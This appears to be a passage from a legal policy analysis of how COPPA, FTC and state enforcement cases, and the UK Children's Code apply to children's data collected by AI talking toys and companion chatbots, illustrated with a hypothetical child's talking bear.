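COPPA also applies to a company that knowingly collects personal information directly from the users of someone else's child-directed service, which can include a toy maker's suppliers. The FTC considered deleting the word "directly", but kept it after companies asked how they could get consent from parents they had no contact with. Ada's words reach the model provider through the toy maker's server, so the provider could argue that it doesn't collect them directly. The toy maker remains responsible for what its suppliers collect on its behalf. The FTC says a company has the actual knowledge that COPPA requires if it receives a signal marking a user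 as a child, however the data reached it. The FTC was discussing advertising, but a prompt stating that the user is six looks like such a signal.

### Which data is personal information

The Rule lists names, addresses, photographs and, since 2013, audio files containing a child's voice. It also lists internet addresses and device numbers that a company could use to recognise someone over time and across services.

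The broadest item in COPPA's definition of personal information is any information about the child or the parents that a company collects online from the child and combines with another item in the definition. "Nobody played with me today" doesn't identify anyone on its own, but it and the rest of the transcript become personal information once the toy company files them under Ada's device number.

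COPPA covers only information that a company collects from a child. It doesn't cover Ada's birthday if a parent typed it in at set-up. Advocates asked the FTC to cover inferences as well, and the agency replied that it could not cover those drawn from sources other than the child. It is therefore unclear whether COPPA covers Ada's score for social skills, which the software calculated from her own words.

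The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, faceprints and gait patterns, to the Rule's definition of personal information. Industry groups wanted the Rule to cover only identifiers that a company actually uses to recognise people. The FTC chose to cover any that "can be used" to do so, because a narrower rule would let companies stockpile identifiers for later use. A toy maker therefore needs consent to collect a child's voiceprint even if it never uses the voiceprint to identify anyone. The FTC dropped a proposal to add all "data derived from voice data", since some of that data can't identify a person. So a guess at a child's mood from her tone of voice is not a biometric identifier, though the recording is still personal information.

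### Notice and consent

Before collecting any data from a child, the company must send parents a notice explaining what data it wants, how it will use the data, who else will receive it and why. The company must also publish a fuller notice online, which since the amendments has to name outside recipients and give their categories. Miko's children's policy in 2025 referred to advertising partners without naming them, which is no longer allowed if a company gives those partners children's data.

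The parent then has to give verifiable consent. Under the Rule, the parent can sign a form, complete a card transaction, talk to trained staff on a call, have official identification checked, or pass a quiz too hard for a 12-year-old in the household, among other methods. A company that does not disclose children's data to third parties can use an easier method, in which the parent replies to an email or text message and the company takes a further step to confirm the reply.

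Parents can agree to the collection of their child's data but refuse its disclosure to third parties. The amendments require the company to get separate consent for disclosure unless it is "integral" to the service, meaning necessary to provide what the customer asked for. Ada's bear cannot answer without its speech-recognition company and its model provider, so the maker needs no separate consent to send them her words for that purpose. The maker would need her parent's separate consent to also give her transcripts to an advertising company, and it could not stop Ada from using the bear if the parent refused.

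### The exception for voice

The FTC added voice recordings to COPPA's list of personal information in 2013. A company then needed a parent's consent before it received a recording of a child, even if a four-year-old who couldn't spell was using voice search to find pictures of dragons. Companies asked for an exemption for recordings that they turned into text and deleted almost at once.

The FTC's 2017 *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* holds that a company collects a recording as soon as it receives one, however quickly it deletes the file. But the FTC promised not to take action against a company for not getting parental consent if it used the recording solely "as a replacement for written words" and deleted it immediately afterwards. The agency reasoned that some children depend on voice commands and that recordings kept so briefly posed little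 risk.

The promise had four limits. It did not apply if the company asked for other personal information by voice, such as a name. The privacy policy had to explain the recording and deletion. The company could not use the recording for anything else before deleting it, such as profiling the child or recognising the speaker. The company still needed consent for any other personal information it collected.

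In 2025 the FTC wrote a similar exception into the Rule itself. Most AI toys fail at least one of its conditions:

| Condition | A voice product that could qualify | An AI toy that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| The company collects the recording "and no other personal information" | Keeps no account or history for the child | Files a transcript under the child's account |
| It uses the recording to answer "a child's specific request" | Plays the song the child asked for | Asks who the child's friends are and remembers the answer |
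| It uses the recording for nothing else | Turns the request into text | Trains a speech recogniser or makes a voiceprint |
| It does not disclose the recording | Uses a supplier that only transcribes it | Lets the supplier keep it for other products |
| It deletes the recording immediately after responding | Keeps it for a few seconds | Keeps it so that parents can listen later |

Keeping transcripts is the easiest failure to overlook. COPPA's exception to parental consent covers only the audio file, so a company that keeps transcripts, as Curio does, needs consent for the conversation even if it deletes the audio. Memory features have a similar effect, because a note that a child likes dragons is kept to improve later chats. Training on the audio is a second use of it, so the exception doesn't apply even if the company deletes the file afterwards.

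Any connected toy sends an internet address along with the sound, and that address can be personal information. A separate exception allows companies to collect such identifiers to run their services, but it too applies only if they collect "no other personal information". Read literally, the rule means that a toy sending both qualifies for neither exception. The FTC almost certainly did not intend this, because voice search needs the internet.

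### Permitted uses and AI training

With consent, a company can use a child's data for the purposes it has disclosed to the parent, including improving its product. Even with consent, it may not make a child disclose more than is "reasonably necessary" to take part in a game or other activity. This limit is easy to apply to a quiz, which doesn't need to know the child's school, but much harder to apply to a toy whose activity is conversation, because the maker can argue that almost any question keeps the conversation going. The FTC considered defining "activity" and decided against it.

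Behavioural advertising, which is based on a child's past behaviour, is legal if the parent opts in. The Rule treats contextual advertising, which matches the content on display, as part of running the service. An advertisement for a dragon film during a dragon story could count as either, since it matches both the story and what the child has just said. If the product chose the film using notes it saved about the child last month, the advertisement would look much more like behavioural advertising.

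The FTC also proposed barring companies from using certain data without consent to prompt children to return to a service. It dropped the proposal as too broad, partly because it would have covered homework reminders, but warned that it could still act against harmful prompts under its general powers over unfair practices.

Summaries often overstate what the amendments require for AI training. In its commentary, the FTC says that "disclosures of a child's personal information to third parties" for payment, advertising or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral to a service and therefore need separate consent. The law firm Akin's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) omits "to third parties", so a reader could easily think the requirement covers all training. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule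 changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) quotes the sentence correctly, but its headline presents it as a change to the Rule.

In that sentence, the FTC explains what it means by "integral", and it is referring to data that leaves the company. The bear's maker needs separate consent to give Ada's transcripts to its model provider for training. It can train its own speech recogniser on her recordings with ordinary consent, provided that the notice disclosed this use. The requirement therefore most affects toy makers that buy their language models from other companies. A developer that runs both a chatbot and the model behind it can train on a child's chats without disclosing them to anyone, although it still needs ordinary consent once it knows the child's age.

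Common Sense Media asked the FTC to advise companies to strip identifying details from most, if not all, of the children's data they use in machine learning. The FTC did not add such a requirement.

### Deletion and security

A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. Since the amendments, the company must also have a written retention policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. The policy must appear in the online notice.

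Epic Games, which makes video games, asked the FTC for an exception to keep players' scores and communications indefinitely, and the certification programme kidSAFE wanted one for products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it lets a company count a fixed retention period from the child's last use. Miko's three-year limit on biometric data is counted this way, though the company would still need a business reason for keeping the data that long.

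The bear's maker would have to set deletion dates for Ada's memory notes and safety alert, as it has for her transcripts. It must also let her parents see the data it has collected from her, have that data deleted and refuse further collection, though the maker may then end the service. Under the Rule, deleted data must no longer exist "in retrievable form", so data in a readable backup would not seem to count as deleted.

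The Rule already required reasonable security. The amendments add a written security programme, with a named employee in charge, a risk assessment at least once a year and regular tests of the safeguards. Before sharing children's data with a supplier, the company must also get written assurances (an email is enough) that the supplier will protect it. Bondu's open console and Miko's exposed audio both came to light before the amendments' April 2026 compliance deadline, while only the older, vaguer duty was binding.

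### Age checks and the general chatbot

A company that wants to find out which users of its general chatbot are children can estimate age from a face or check an identity document, but both methods collect personal information. If a user turns out to be 11, the company has collected that information from a child without a parent's consent. In the 2025 commentary, the FTC declined to make an exception for photographs used to estimate age.

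Less than a year later, the FTC took a different approach in its *COPPA* policy statement of 25 February 2026. It will not act against a general or mixed-audience service for collecting data to determine users' ages without parental consent. To qualify, the service must use the data only for that purpose, protect it, delete it promptly and explain the practice in its privacy policy. It must also take reasonable steps to choose a reasonably accurate method and to check that any outside company it uses will protect and delete the data. Services aimed mainly at children, such as Ada's bear, do not benefit because they have to treat every user as a child anyway.

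The FTC's enforcement policy statement does not change the COPPA Rule, and the agency can withdraw the statement. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) describes it as the agency's first step towards resolving the conflict between age checks and COPPA. The FTC also plans to review the Rule.

The policy makes age checks less risky for companies, but they still have to act on the results. If a check identifies a user as 11, the FTC says, the company has actual knowledge that the user is a child. The chatbot's developer then needs a parent's consent to keep collecting the child's chats, and the duties on use, security and deletion apply to it much as they do to the bear's maker. A competitor that never checks may avoid all this. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, called this the "actual knowledge" paradox and suggested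 that 2026 might be the year it "begins to unwind", according to IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. That seems optimistic while it still costs companies less not to know their users' ages.

The type of age check also matters. OpenAI predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. This puts 11-year-olds and 17-year-olds in the same group, so the prediction by itself probably does not give the company actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

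### Certification and penalties

Companies can join a safe harbour programme, a private certification scheme with guidelines that the FTC has approved. A member that follows the guidelines counts as complying with the Rule. The programmes include PRIVO, iKeepSafe, CARU, the Entertainment Software Rating Board's scheme and kidSAFE, which certified Hello Barbie. Each programme must review its members at least once a year.

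The amendments require these reviews to cover security as well as privacy. The FTC adopted this requirement despite kidSAFE's objection that certification programmes were not competent to assess a company's security programme. Certification programmes must now publish lists of the products they have certified. They do not have to publish their assessments, so a parent can check that a toy is certified without learning what the reviewer found. The FTC feared that publishing the assessments would expose confidential information and discourage reviewers from recording problems.

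A company that breaks the COPPA Rule faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, a maximum the FTC set in January 2025. If a court counted each child as one violation, a toy maker with 1,000 young users could in theory owe about $53 million.

State attorneys general, like the FTC, can bring COPPA cases, as Khan (2025) pointed out in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Re COPPA Amendments*. The 2026 policy on age checks does not bind the attorneys general. Parents cannot sue under COPPA, but they can sometimes sue over the same conduct under state law, as a federal appeals court allowed in *Jones v. Google* in 2022.

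### Teenagers and the bills in Congress

COPPA's protection ends on a child's thirteenth birthday. If a company knows a user is 13, COPPA does not stop it from keeping her conversations and training on them without asking her parents. Most of the minors in Character.AI's records are probably too old to be covered. COPPA also regulates how companies handle children's data but not what their products say, so a toy could comply fully with the Rule and still give a child dangerous advice.

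Congress had not changed the law by August 2026, but on 29 June the House of Representatives passed a package of online safety bills by 267 votes to 117. The package would strengthen data privacy for teenagers as well as younger children, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. But the House left out a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that senators consider this duty essential.

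On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act, one of four proposals it advanced that day to protect children from addictive design and AI chatbots (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The dispute is mainly about how far platforms should be held responsible for harm to minors, but it also delays the House's privacy provisions for teenagers, because both chambers have to pass the same text before any of it can become law.

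## Enforcement of COPPA against talking products

Settled cases against the toy maker VTech (2018), Amazon over Alexa (2023) and the robot maker Apitor (2025) show how the US government has applied COPPA to connected toys and voice assistants. The FTC investigates such cases but must refer them to the Justice Department to seek a civil penalty, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains. All three companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the complaints give only the government's side, which no court has tested.

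| | VTech | Amazon's Alexa | Apitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Messaging app for electronic toys | Voice assistant with a children's mode | App that controls robot kits |
| Conduct alleged | Collected children's data without proper notice or consent, and protected it badly | Kept children's recordings indefinitely, and kept transcripts after parents asked for deletion | Let another company's code take children's precise location |
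| Legal theory | COPPA: notice, consent, security. FTC Act: deception about encryption | COPPA: retention, deletion, notice. FTC Act: deception and unfair practices | COPPA: notice and consent |
| Civil penalty | $650,000 | $25 million | $500,000, suspended |
| Main changes required | A security programme, with outside audits for 20 years | Delete the data of inactive child profiles; keep deleted data out of later products | Get parents' consent, delete data taken without it, check outside software |

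### VTech's messaging app

VTech's Kid Connect app let children send text messages, photos and voice recordings to contacts their parents had approved. The children were talking to people, not a toy, but VTech held some of the same kinds of files that an AI toy produces. The app had about 638,000 children's accounts by November 2015, according to the FTC (2018).

That month VTech learned from a journalist that a hacker had broken into its network. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC (2018) says the hacker entered through a test version of the site and crossed to the live one. VTech stored parents' names, home addresses and email addresses there in readable text. It had encrypted the children's photos and audio, but the hacker also reached a database containing the decryption keys. Because VTech linked children's records to their parents', the hacker could have matched a child's photo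 with the child's home address.

The government accused VTech of violating COPPA by failing to give parents proper notice, having no adequate way to check that the person registering was a parent, and failing to take reasonable care of the data. It also charged VTech under the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. VTech's privacy policy had promised to encrypt most of the personal information that people submitted when they registered, but the FTC said the company had encrypted none of it.

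VTech's $650,000 penalty came to about a dollar for each child's Kid Connect account. The order, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff’s Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018), also required VTech to write a security programme, put a named employee in charge of it and test its safeguards regularly. The FTC's 2025 amendments now require much the same of every company that COPPA covers.

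VTech was the FTC's first children's privacy case about connected toys. Campaigners had filed a complaint about My Friend Cayla 13 months earlier, but it had not led to a case by then. The security charge against VTech would fit Bondu's open web console quite well, since Bondu also left children's records exposed and learned of it from an outsider. Bondu's lawyers could answer that the company shut the console quickly and found no sign of misuse apart from the researchers' access, whereas a thief took VTech's data.

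### How long Amazon kept children's voices

In May 2018, Amazon launched a children's version of its smart speaker, the Echo Dot Kids Edition, along with parental controls and a paid library of audiobooks, games and stories. A parent set up a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023).

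Each time a child spoke to Alexa, Amazon saved an audio file and a transcript and linked both to the child's profile. It also saved anything the child told Alexa to remember. By default it kept the recordings and transcripts forever, even if nobody had used the profile for years.

Until September 2019, a parent who wanted to delete the recordings had to use Amazon's online deletion options or contact customer service. That month, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it, Amazon added a setting that deleted recordings automatically after three or 18 months, but it left the default unchanged.

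Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to answer their commands, to let parents review them and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The complaint tests each reason against COPPA's limit on how long a company may keep a child's data. Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. Parents may well want to listen to old recordings, but that doesn't require Amazon to store them forever.

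The third reason is the complaint's weakest. The complaint says Amazon did not need to keep recordings indefinitely to improve Alexa, but does not explain why or suggest a reasonable period. An engineer could reply that old recordings become useful again whenever the company trains a new model. The case therefore gives other companies little guidance on whether they may keep recordings of children for, say, five years.

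### Deleted recordings and surviving transcripts

Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's voice recordings at any time. But until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased only the audio. It kept the transcript in other data stores and could still use it to improve its products. The play button and the written text both disappeared from the parent's screen, so any reasonable parent would have thought that both files were gone.

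The government treated this as deception under the FTC Act and as a failure to honour parents' right to deletion under COPPA. The same charges could apply to a toy maker that deleted a child's recordings at a parent's request but kept the transcripts or memory notes without telling the parent.

Amazon also kept location data from the Alexa app that users had asked it to delete, though this part of the complaint concerns users in general. The company discovered the problem in February 2018, marked it as corrected that October, learned six months later that it had not been fixed, and was still finding related errors in early 2022.

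According to the complaint, 30,000 Amazon employees also had access to Alexa users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and about half of them had no business reason for it. The complaint does not allege that these employees listened to recordings of children.

### Why the recordings were valuable

Children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults, and the complaint argues that their recordings therefore gave Amazon "a valuable data bank for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children". A speech recogniser trained mainly on adults will make more mistakes with a four-year-old who says "wabbit" for "rabbit", and the obvious remedy is to train it on recordings of other four-year-olds. Hundreds of thousands of children were supplying Amazon with recordings at no extra cost.

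The complaint includes no estimate of the recordings' monetary value or of how much they improved Alexa. In its public reply, Amazon denied breaking the law but confirmed that it kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly "to provide and improve our services".

Amazon also replied that it had obtained verifiable parental consent, had discussed its approach with the FTC before launch, never sold customers' data and showed children no interest-based advertising in Amazon Kids. The complaint doesn't contradict any of these points. Its COPPA charges are that, after parents had agreed to the recording, Amazon kept too much data for too long and gave parents incomplete information about deletion.

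The charges against Amazon concerned indefinite storage and broken promises. None treated training on children's data as a violation in itself, although Samuel Levine, then the FTC's director of consumer protection, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". A company that told parents about the training, got their consent and deleted the recordings after a year could argue that it had done nothing Amazon was accused of.

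### What the Alexa order left alone

Amazon's $25 million penalty came to about $31 per child's profile. The company's annual revenue then exceeded $380 billion, so it took in $25 million roughly every 35 minutes.

The final order, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023), requires Amazon to identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months. Amazon then has 90 days to delete the child's data, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. It must also honour deletion requests for transcripts as well as audio, explain its practices publicly and tell users about the case.

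These deletion rules set no time limit on keeping the recordings of a child who continues to use Alexa. A child who uses it from age four to twelve could build up eight years of recordings if no parent deletes them. The order did not prevent this, but the amended COPPA Rule now should, because it explicitly bans indefinite retention.

Once Amazon has deleted a child's data, the order bars it from using the data to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models and inferences. However, Amazon may continue to use any data product that it made before the deletion. It can therefore delete a child's recordings and keep a speech recogniser that learned from them. (The clause also refers to the wrong sections of the order, apparently a numbering slip that survived from the draft.)

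The FTC has made other companies destroy models trained on data they should not have had, as the attorneys general pointed out in the Character.AI bankruptcy. It may have asked for less in this case because parents had consented to the original recordings. The order takes away little of the commercial benefit, because a company that trains its model before deleting the recordings keeps most of their value.

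### Apitor and children's locations

Apitor, a company in Shenzhen, sells robot kits for children aged 6 to 14, who program the robots with a free app. The government's case against Apitor concerned the children's location. The government did not accuse the company of collecting what children said, and the robots do not hold conversations.

On Android phones, the app asked for permission to use the phone's location. The stated reason was to connect to the robot by Bluetooth, and the robot would not connect without permission. But the app also contained JPush, code from the Chinese company Jiguang that helps app makers send notifications and measure use. Once a user gave permission, the app began sending precise locations to JPush's servers in the background. It probably did so for thousands of children, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil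 Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025).

Jiguang's privacy policy allowed it to use locations for advertising and to share them with other companies. The complaint contains no evidence that Jiguang did either with these children's data. Apitor said in its privacy policy that it was committed to complying with COPPA, but did not mention that anyone else was collecting locations.

The government charged Apitor with failing to notify parents and get their consent. The order requires the company to do both in future and to delete the data it already has unless parents agree that it can keep them. According to the FTC, Apitor must also make sure any outside software in its products complies with COPPA. CyberScoop reports that the company faces ten years of compliance monitoring. Apitor has paid nothing, because the court found that it could not afford the $500,000 penalty and suspended it.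 The company will owe the full amount if it lied about its finances.

The Apitor case matters for AI toys, even though Apitor's robots did not talk, because the government held the company responsible for data that another company's code collected. The location tracker that Cybernews found in the app for Loona is a close match, but the government would have to show that children used that app themselves.

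### The complaint about Snap's My AI

The FTC has come close to suing over a language-model chatbot at least once. On 16 January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over the "risks and harms" that Snapchat's My AI chatbot allegedly caused young users.

Almost nothing else about the complaint is public. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) says the investigation began as a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement. The FTC then investigated other possible violations of the FTC Act and found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to. The statement does not mention COPPA. Bloomberg Law called the matter a potential child privacy lawsuit, but nobody outside the government and Snap can tell how far the complaint dealt with conversation data.

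The FTC does not usually announce referrals, but it announced this one. Its three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral four days before a Republican administration took office, and the FTC recorded the two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, Ferguson (2025) called the meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. He promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed the complaint.

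Ferguson soon became the FTC's chairman. In August 2025 Snap told investors that regulators were still scrutinizing My AI, and argued that the FTC had relied on inaccurate and unproven claims (Swift, 2025, *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*). No public court filing appears to have followed.

Ferguson's constitutional objection may be less of an obstacle to a COPPA case. If the government punishes a company for what its chatbot tells a teenager, the company can argue that the replies are protected speech. It would find that argument harder to make about a transcript it had promised to delete.

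### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC opened a study of chatbots that act as companions. It sent separate orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but none to a toy maker. It used its power to demand information for research without a specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving an order did not mean a company was accused of wrongdoing.

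The FTC asked how each company makes money from users' engagement, how it processes what they type, and how it uses or shares personal information from their chats. It also asked how companies test for harm to children, enforce their age limits and comply with COPPA. Holyoak (2025) added in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the study would ask whether companies collect, keep, share or sell data differently depending on a user's age.

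Honest answers would fill some of the largest gaps in the public evidence, including whether OpenAI and Meta train on teenagers' chats. The companies also know how much time each age group spends with their chatbots and how much money that time brings in.

In June 2026, nine months after sending the orders, the FTC had still not published a report, though its chairman said one was forthcoming. The report may not show what any particular company does, because FTC studies of this kind often describe practices across an industry without attributing each one.

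### Privacy claims by the states

State attorneys general have publicly gone further than the FTC. Kentucky's claims against Character.AI concern parental consent and the use of minors' disclosures for training. They involve a language-model companion, unlike the three settled federal cases. The claims remain unproven, and the company's bankruptcy may leave little money for a penalty.

West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Most of what is known about the complaint concerns safety. The state alleges that Snap released My AI to minors after too little testing and misled families about the risks. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), drawing on the attorney general's announcement, also describes two privacy claims. One is that My AI can obtain a child's location even when the child is using Ghost Mode, which hides the location from friends.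 The other challenges the statement in Snap's privacy policy that it does not share private communications with service providers, citing how Snap handles children's conversations.

Snap's description of Ghost Mode may be accurate, since hiding a location from friends is different from hiding it from Snap. The state would need to show that families reasonably understood the setting to cover the chatbot too. The state's claim about private communications looks stronger if Snap did send children's chats to an outside company, because Snap's policy would then have been false.

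West Virginia filed its consumer protection suit against Snap in state court. States must bring COPPA suits in federal court, so this does not appear to be a COPPA case. Consumer protection law can protect a 15-year-old, whom COPPA does not cover, but a deception claim depends on what the company promised. This claim would be much harder to make if Snap had openly told families that it shared children's chats with suppliers.

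### Penalties and the cases nobody has brought

The penalties for talking products are small compared with some others for children's privacy violations. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube, and a judge approved the order in December 2025. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million, 16 times Amazon's penalty, although a judge refused to approve a related settlement in September 2026.

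So far, the government has penalised VTech for poor security, Amazon for storing data indefinitely and deleting it incompletely, and Apitor for tracking location without disclosing it, though Apitor has not had to pay. It also charged VTech and Apitor with failing to obtain parental consent. It did not punish any of the three companies for choosing advertisements based on a child's conversation, selling transcripts or designing a toy to draw out personal details. Amazon's case involved training on recordings, but only because the company had kept them too long.

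As of 31 May 2026, the most recent entries on the FTC's list of children's privacy cases included no case against a language-model toy or companion chatbot. The agency has since confirmed a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under the FTC Act. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, does not describe the investigation as a COPPA case or identify the conduct under investigation.

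FTC investigations are usually private and slow, so the lack of a case does not mean that regulators have examined AI toys and found them lawful. VTech settled 26 months after it learned of the hack, and the Alexa complaint came almost four years after the FTC's first demand for information. If the FTC had opened an investigation of an AI toy in December 2025, when senators began questioning Miko, then at the same pace a case would become public between early 2028 and late 2029. A child who was six at the start would by then be at least eight, and the toy might no longer be on sale.

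## The UK Children's Code, European law and their enforcement

COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13, but Britain's Children's Code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, covers online services that anyone under 18 is likely to use. It therefore applies to chatbots popular with teenagers as well as to talking toys, even if the company does not know that a particular user is a child. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out the Code's 15 standards in *Age appropriate design* and gave companies until September 2021 to conform. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide on Northern Ireland's official business website, lists connected toys among the services covered.

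The Code explains how companies should apply existing data protection law, chiefly the UK GDPR, which Britain kept from European law after Brexit. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they judge whether a company has complied. Breaking one of its standards is not an offence in itself, so if a toy maker ignored one, the ICO would have to show a breach of the UK GDPR before it could order changes or impose a fine. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

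The UK GDPR is also more flexible than COPPA about permission. A company needs a "lawful basis" for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. Others include needing the data to fulfil a contract and having a legitimate interest that the child's rights do not override. If the company relies on consent and the child is under 13, a parent must give it.

### The Code applied to Ada's bear

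One of the ICO's examples in *Connected toys and devices* is a talking teddy bear that records a child and sends the data to the company's servers to personalise its replies. Ada's bear works in roughly this way. The Code does not cover a toy that stores all its data internally and never connects to the internet, because the company never receives the data. A maker could therefore avoid the Code if it managed to fit the language model into the bear and kept the bear offline.

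The first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. This comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and the ICO's *Processing data through connected toys and devices* links it to particular rights in the Convention, including privacy and health. The bear's maker may still earn a profit, but the ICO considers a company's commercial interests unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. An alert telling Ada's parents that nobody played with her could well be in her interests, but it is hard to see how she benefits if the company keeps it after they have read it.

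Before launch, the maker has to write a data protection impact assessment, which describes what data the company will collect and why, the risks to the people concerned, and how the company will reduce them. For the bear, the assessment would have to cover the speech-recognition company, the model provider, the memory notes and the recording of Ada's brother Tom.

The Code's data minimisation standard lets a company collect and keep only the minimum data it needs for the parts of the service in which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged". If a child asks for a dragon story without knowing that the software is scoring her social skills, the company would struggle to justify the score. The company could offer long-term memory as a separate choice, and it would need a reason to keep transcripts for 90 days rather than, say, seven.

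The standard on sharing forbids a company to disclose children's data without a compelling reason. The bear needs its two suppliers to function, which is reason enough to send them Ada's words. If the model provider also wanted to train its own models on her words, the maker would need a separate compelling reason, and improving the models probably isn't one. The ICO's *Connected toys and devices*, an audit checklist that shares its title with another of the code's standards, requires clarity about which companies process the data and what each is responsible for. A maker that hasn't mapped its data flows or lacks suitable contracts may breach several articles of the UK GDPR.

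Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics. A company has to keep it off by default unless it can show a compelling reason not to. The social-skills score is clearly profiling, and the note that Ada likes dragons arguably is too. A maker could defend using the note to choose a story, but would find it much harder to defend using it to choose an advertisement for a dragon film.

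The standard on nudge techniques is the hardest to apply to conversation. It bars designs that encourage children to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. On a website, a nudge might be a large "yes" button beside a tiny "no", but the bear can just ask, "Who plays dragons with you?" As under COPPA, the maker could argue that any one question only keeps the game going. A regulator would therefore need many transcripts to show that the bear regularly asked for more than its games required.

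Under the connected toys standard, a toy should make it obvious when it is recording, for example with a light, and a company should not collect personal data while the toy is only listening for its wake word. Families should also be able to switch the connection off. Ada's bear could meet the standard if it discards all sound until it detects the wake word. Curio's Grok, which joined conversations not addressed to it, would have more difficulty.

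### The duty in the 2025 Act

Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, puts part of this approach into the law itself by amending the UK GDPR's rule that companies must build data protection into their products. Companies whose online services children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters". These are how best to protect and support children who use the service, and the fact that children may understand the risks less well than adults and have different needs at different ages. The 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* credits the amendment to Baroness Beeban Kidron, the campaign group's honorary president.

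The duty gives the ICO a more direct way to act against a company that designs one system for both six-year-olds and adults. However, it requires the company only to take these matters into account, not to reach a particular result. It also exempts "preventive or counselling services". A children's helpline needs that exemption, but the maker of a chatbot that poses as a therapist might try to claim it.

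The ICO revised its general guidance on children's data on 15 May 2026 to reflect the Act, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*. It did not revise the Children's Code at the same time, though Mondaq reports that changes should follow.

The ICO's June guidance on smart products, announced in *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), was the closest it came that year to new guidance on AI toys. Most makers of smart products will have to carry out an impact assessment, with "an even higher bar" if children may use them. They must also keep each product secure throughout its lifetime with updates and encryption. *New guidance published by the ICO* (2026), a note by the law firm Trethowans, includes toys among the smart products on the market. The ICO has also been preparing a code of practice on AI. In May, one of its officials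 said that it was interested in how chatbots gather and use an individual's data over time, as Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says*, and the same question applies to a toy's memory notes.

### The inquiry into Snap's My AI

The ICO's most detailed published inquiry into a chatbot used by minors concerned Snap's My AI. Snap released the chatbot to paying Snapchat subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. Between those dates, about 35% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. The FTC later referred a case about My AI to the US Justice Department.

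The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how Snap handled a teenager's message to its chatbot, My AI. Snap sent the message to OpenAI, along with earlier messages, the user's age group and, if the user had shared it, their city. OpenAI's model wrote the reply. If Snap's software detected an interest in buying something, Snap also sent the message and reply to Microsoft, with an identifier and the user's IP address. Microsoft then supplied an advertisement that appeared inside My AI's reply. Snap's contract barred Microsoft from using the data to profile users. Snap kept text conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account.

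Snap was showing advertisements inside My AI's replies three years before OpenAI began showing them beside ChatGPT's. Snap assessed the risk that unsuitable advertisements would reach 13- to 17-year-olds, so it evidently did not exclude that age group from advertising altogether.

In March 2023, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting, which took place on 20 April, the day after My AI reached every UK user. The ICO then asked to see the impact assessment, and Snap replied that it "was not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO formally demanded it on 19 May and had unredacted copies of all four versions by 5 June. It opened an investigation later that month.

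On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which set out provisional findings and gave the company a chance to respond. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment, but did not propose a fine. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) stressed that nobody should yet conclude that Snap had broken the law.

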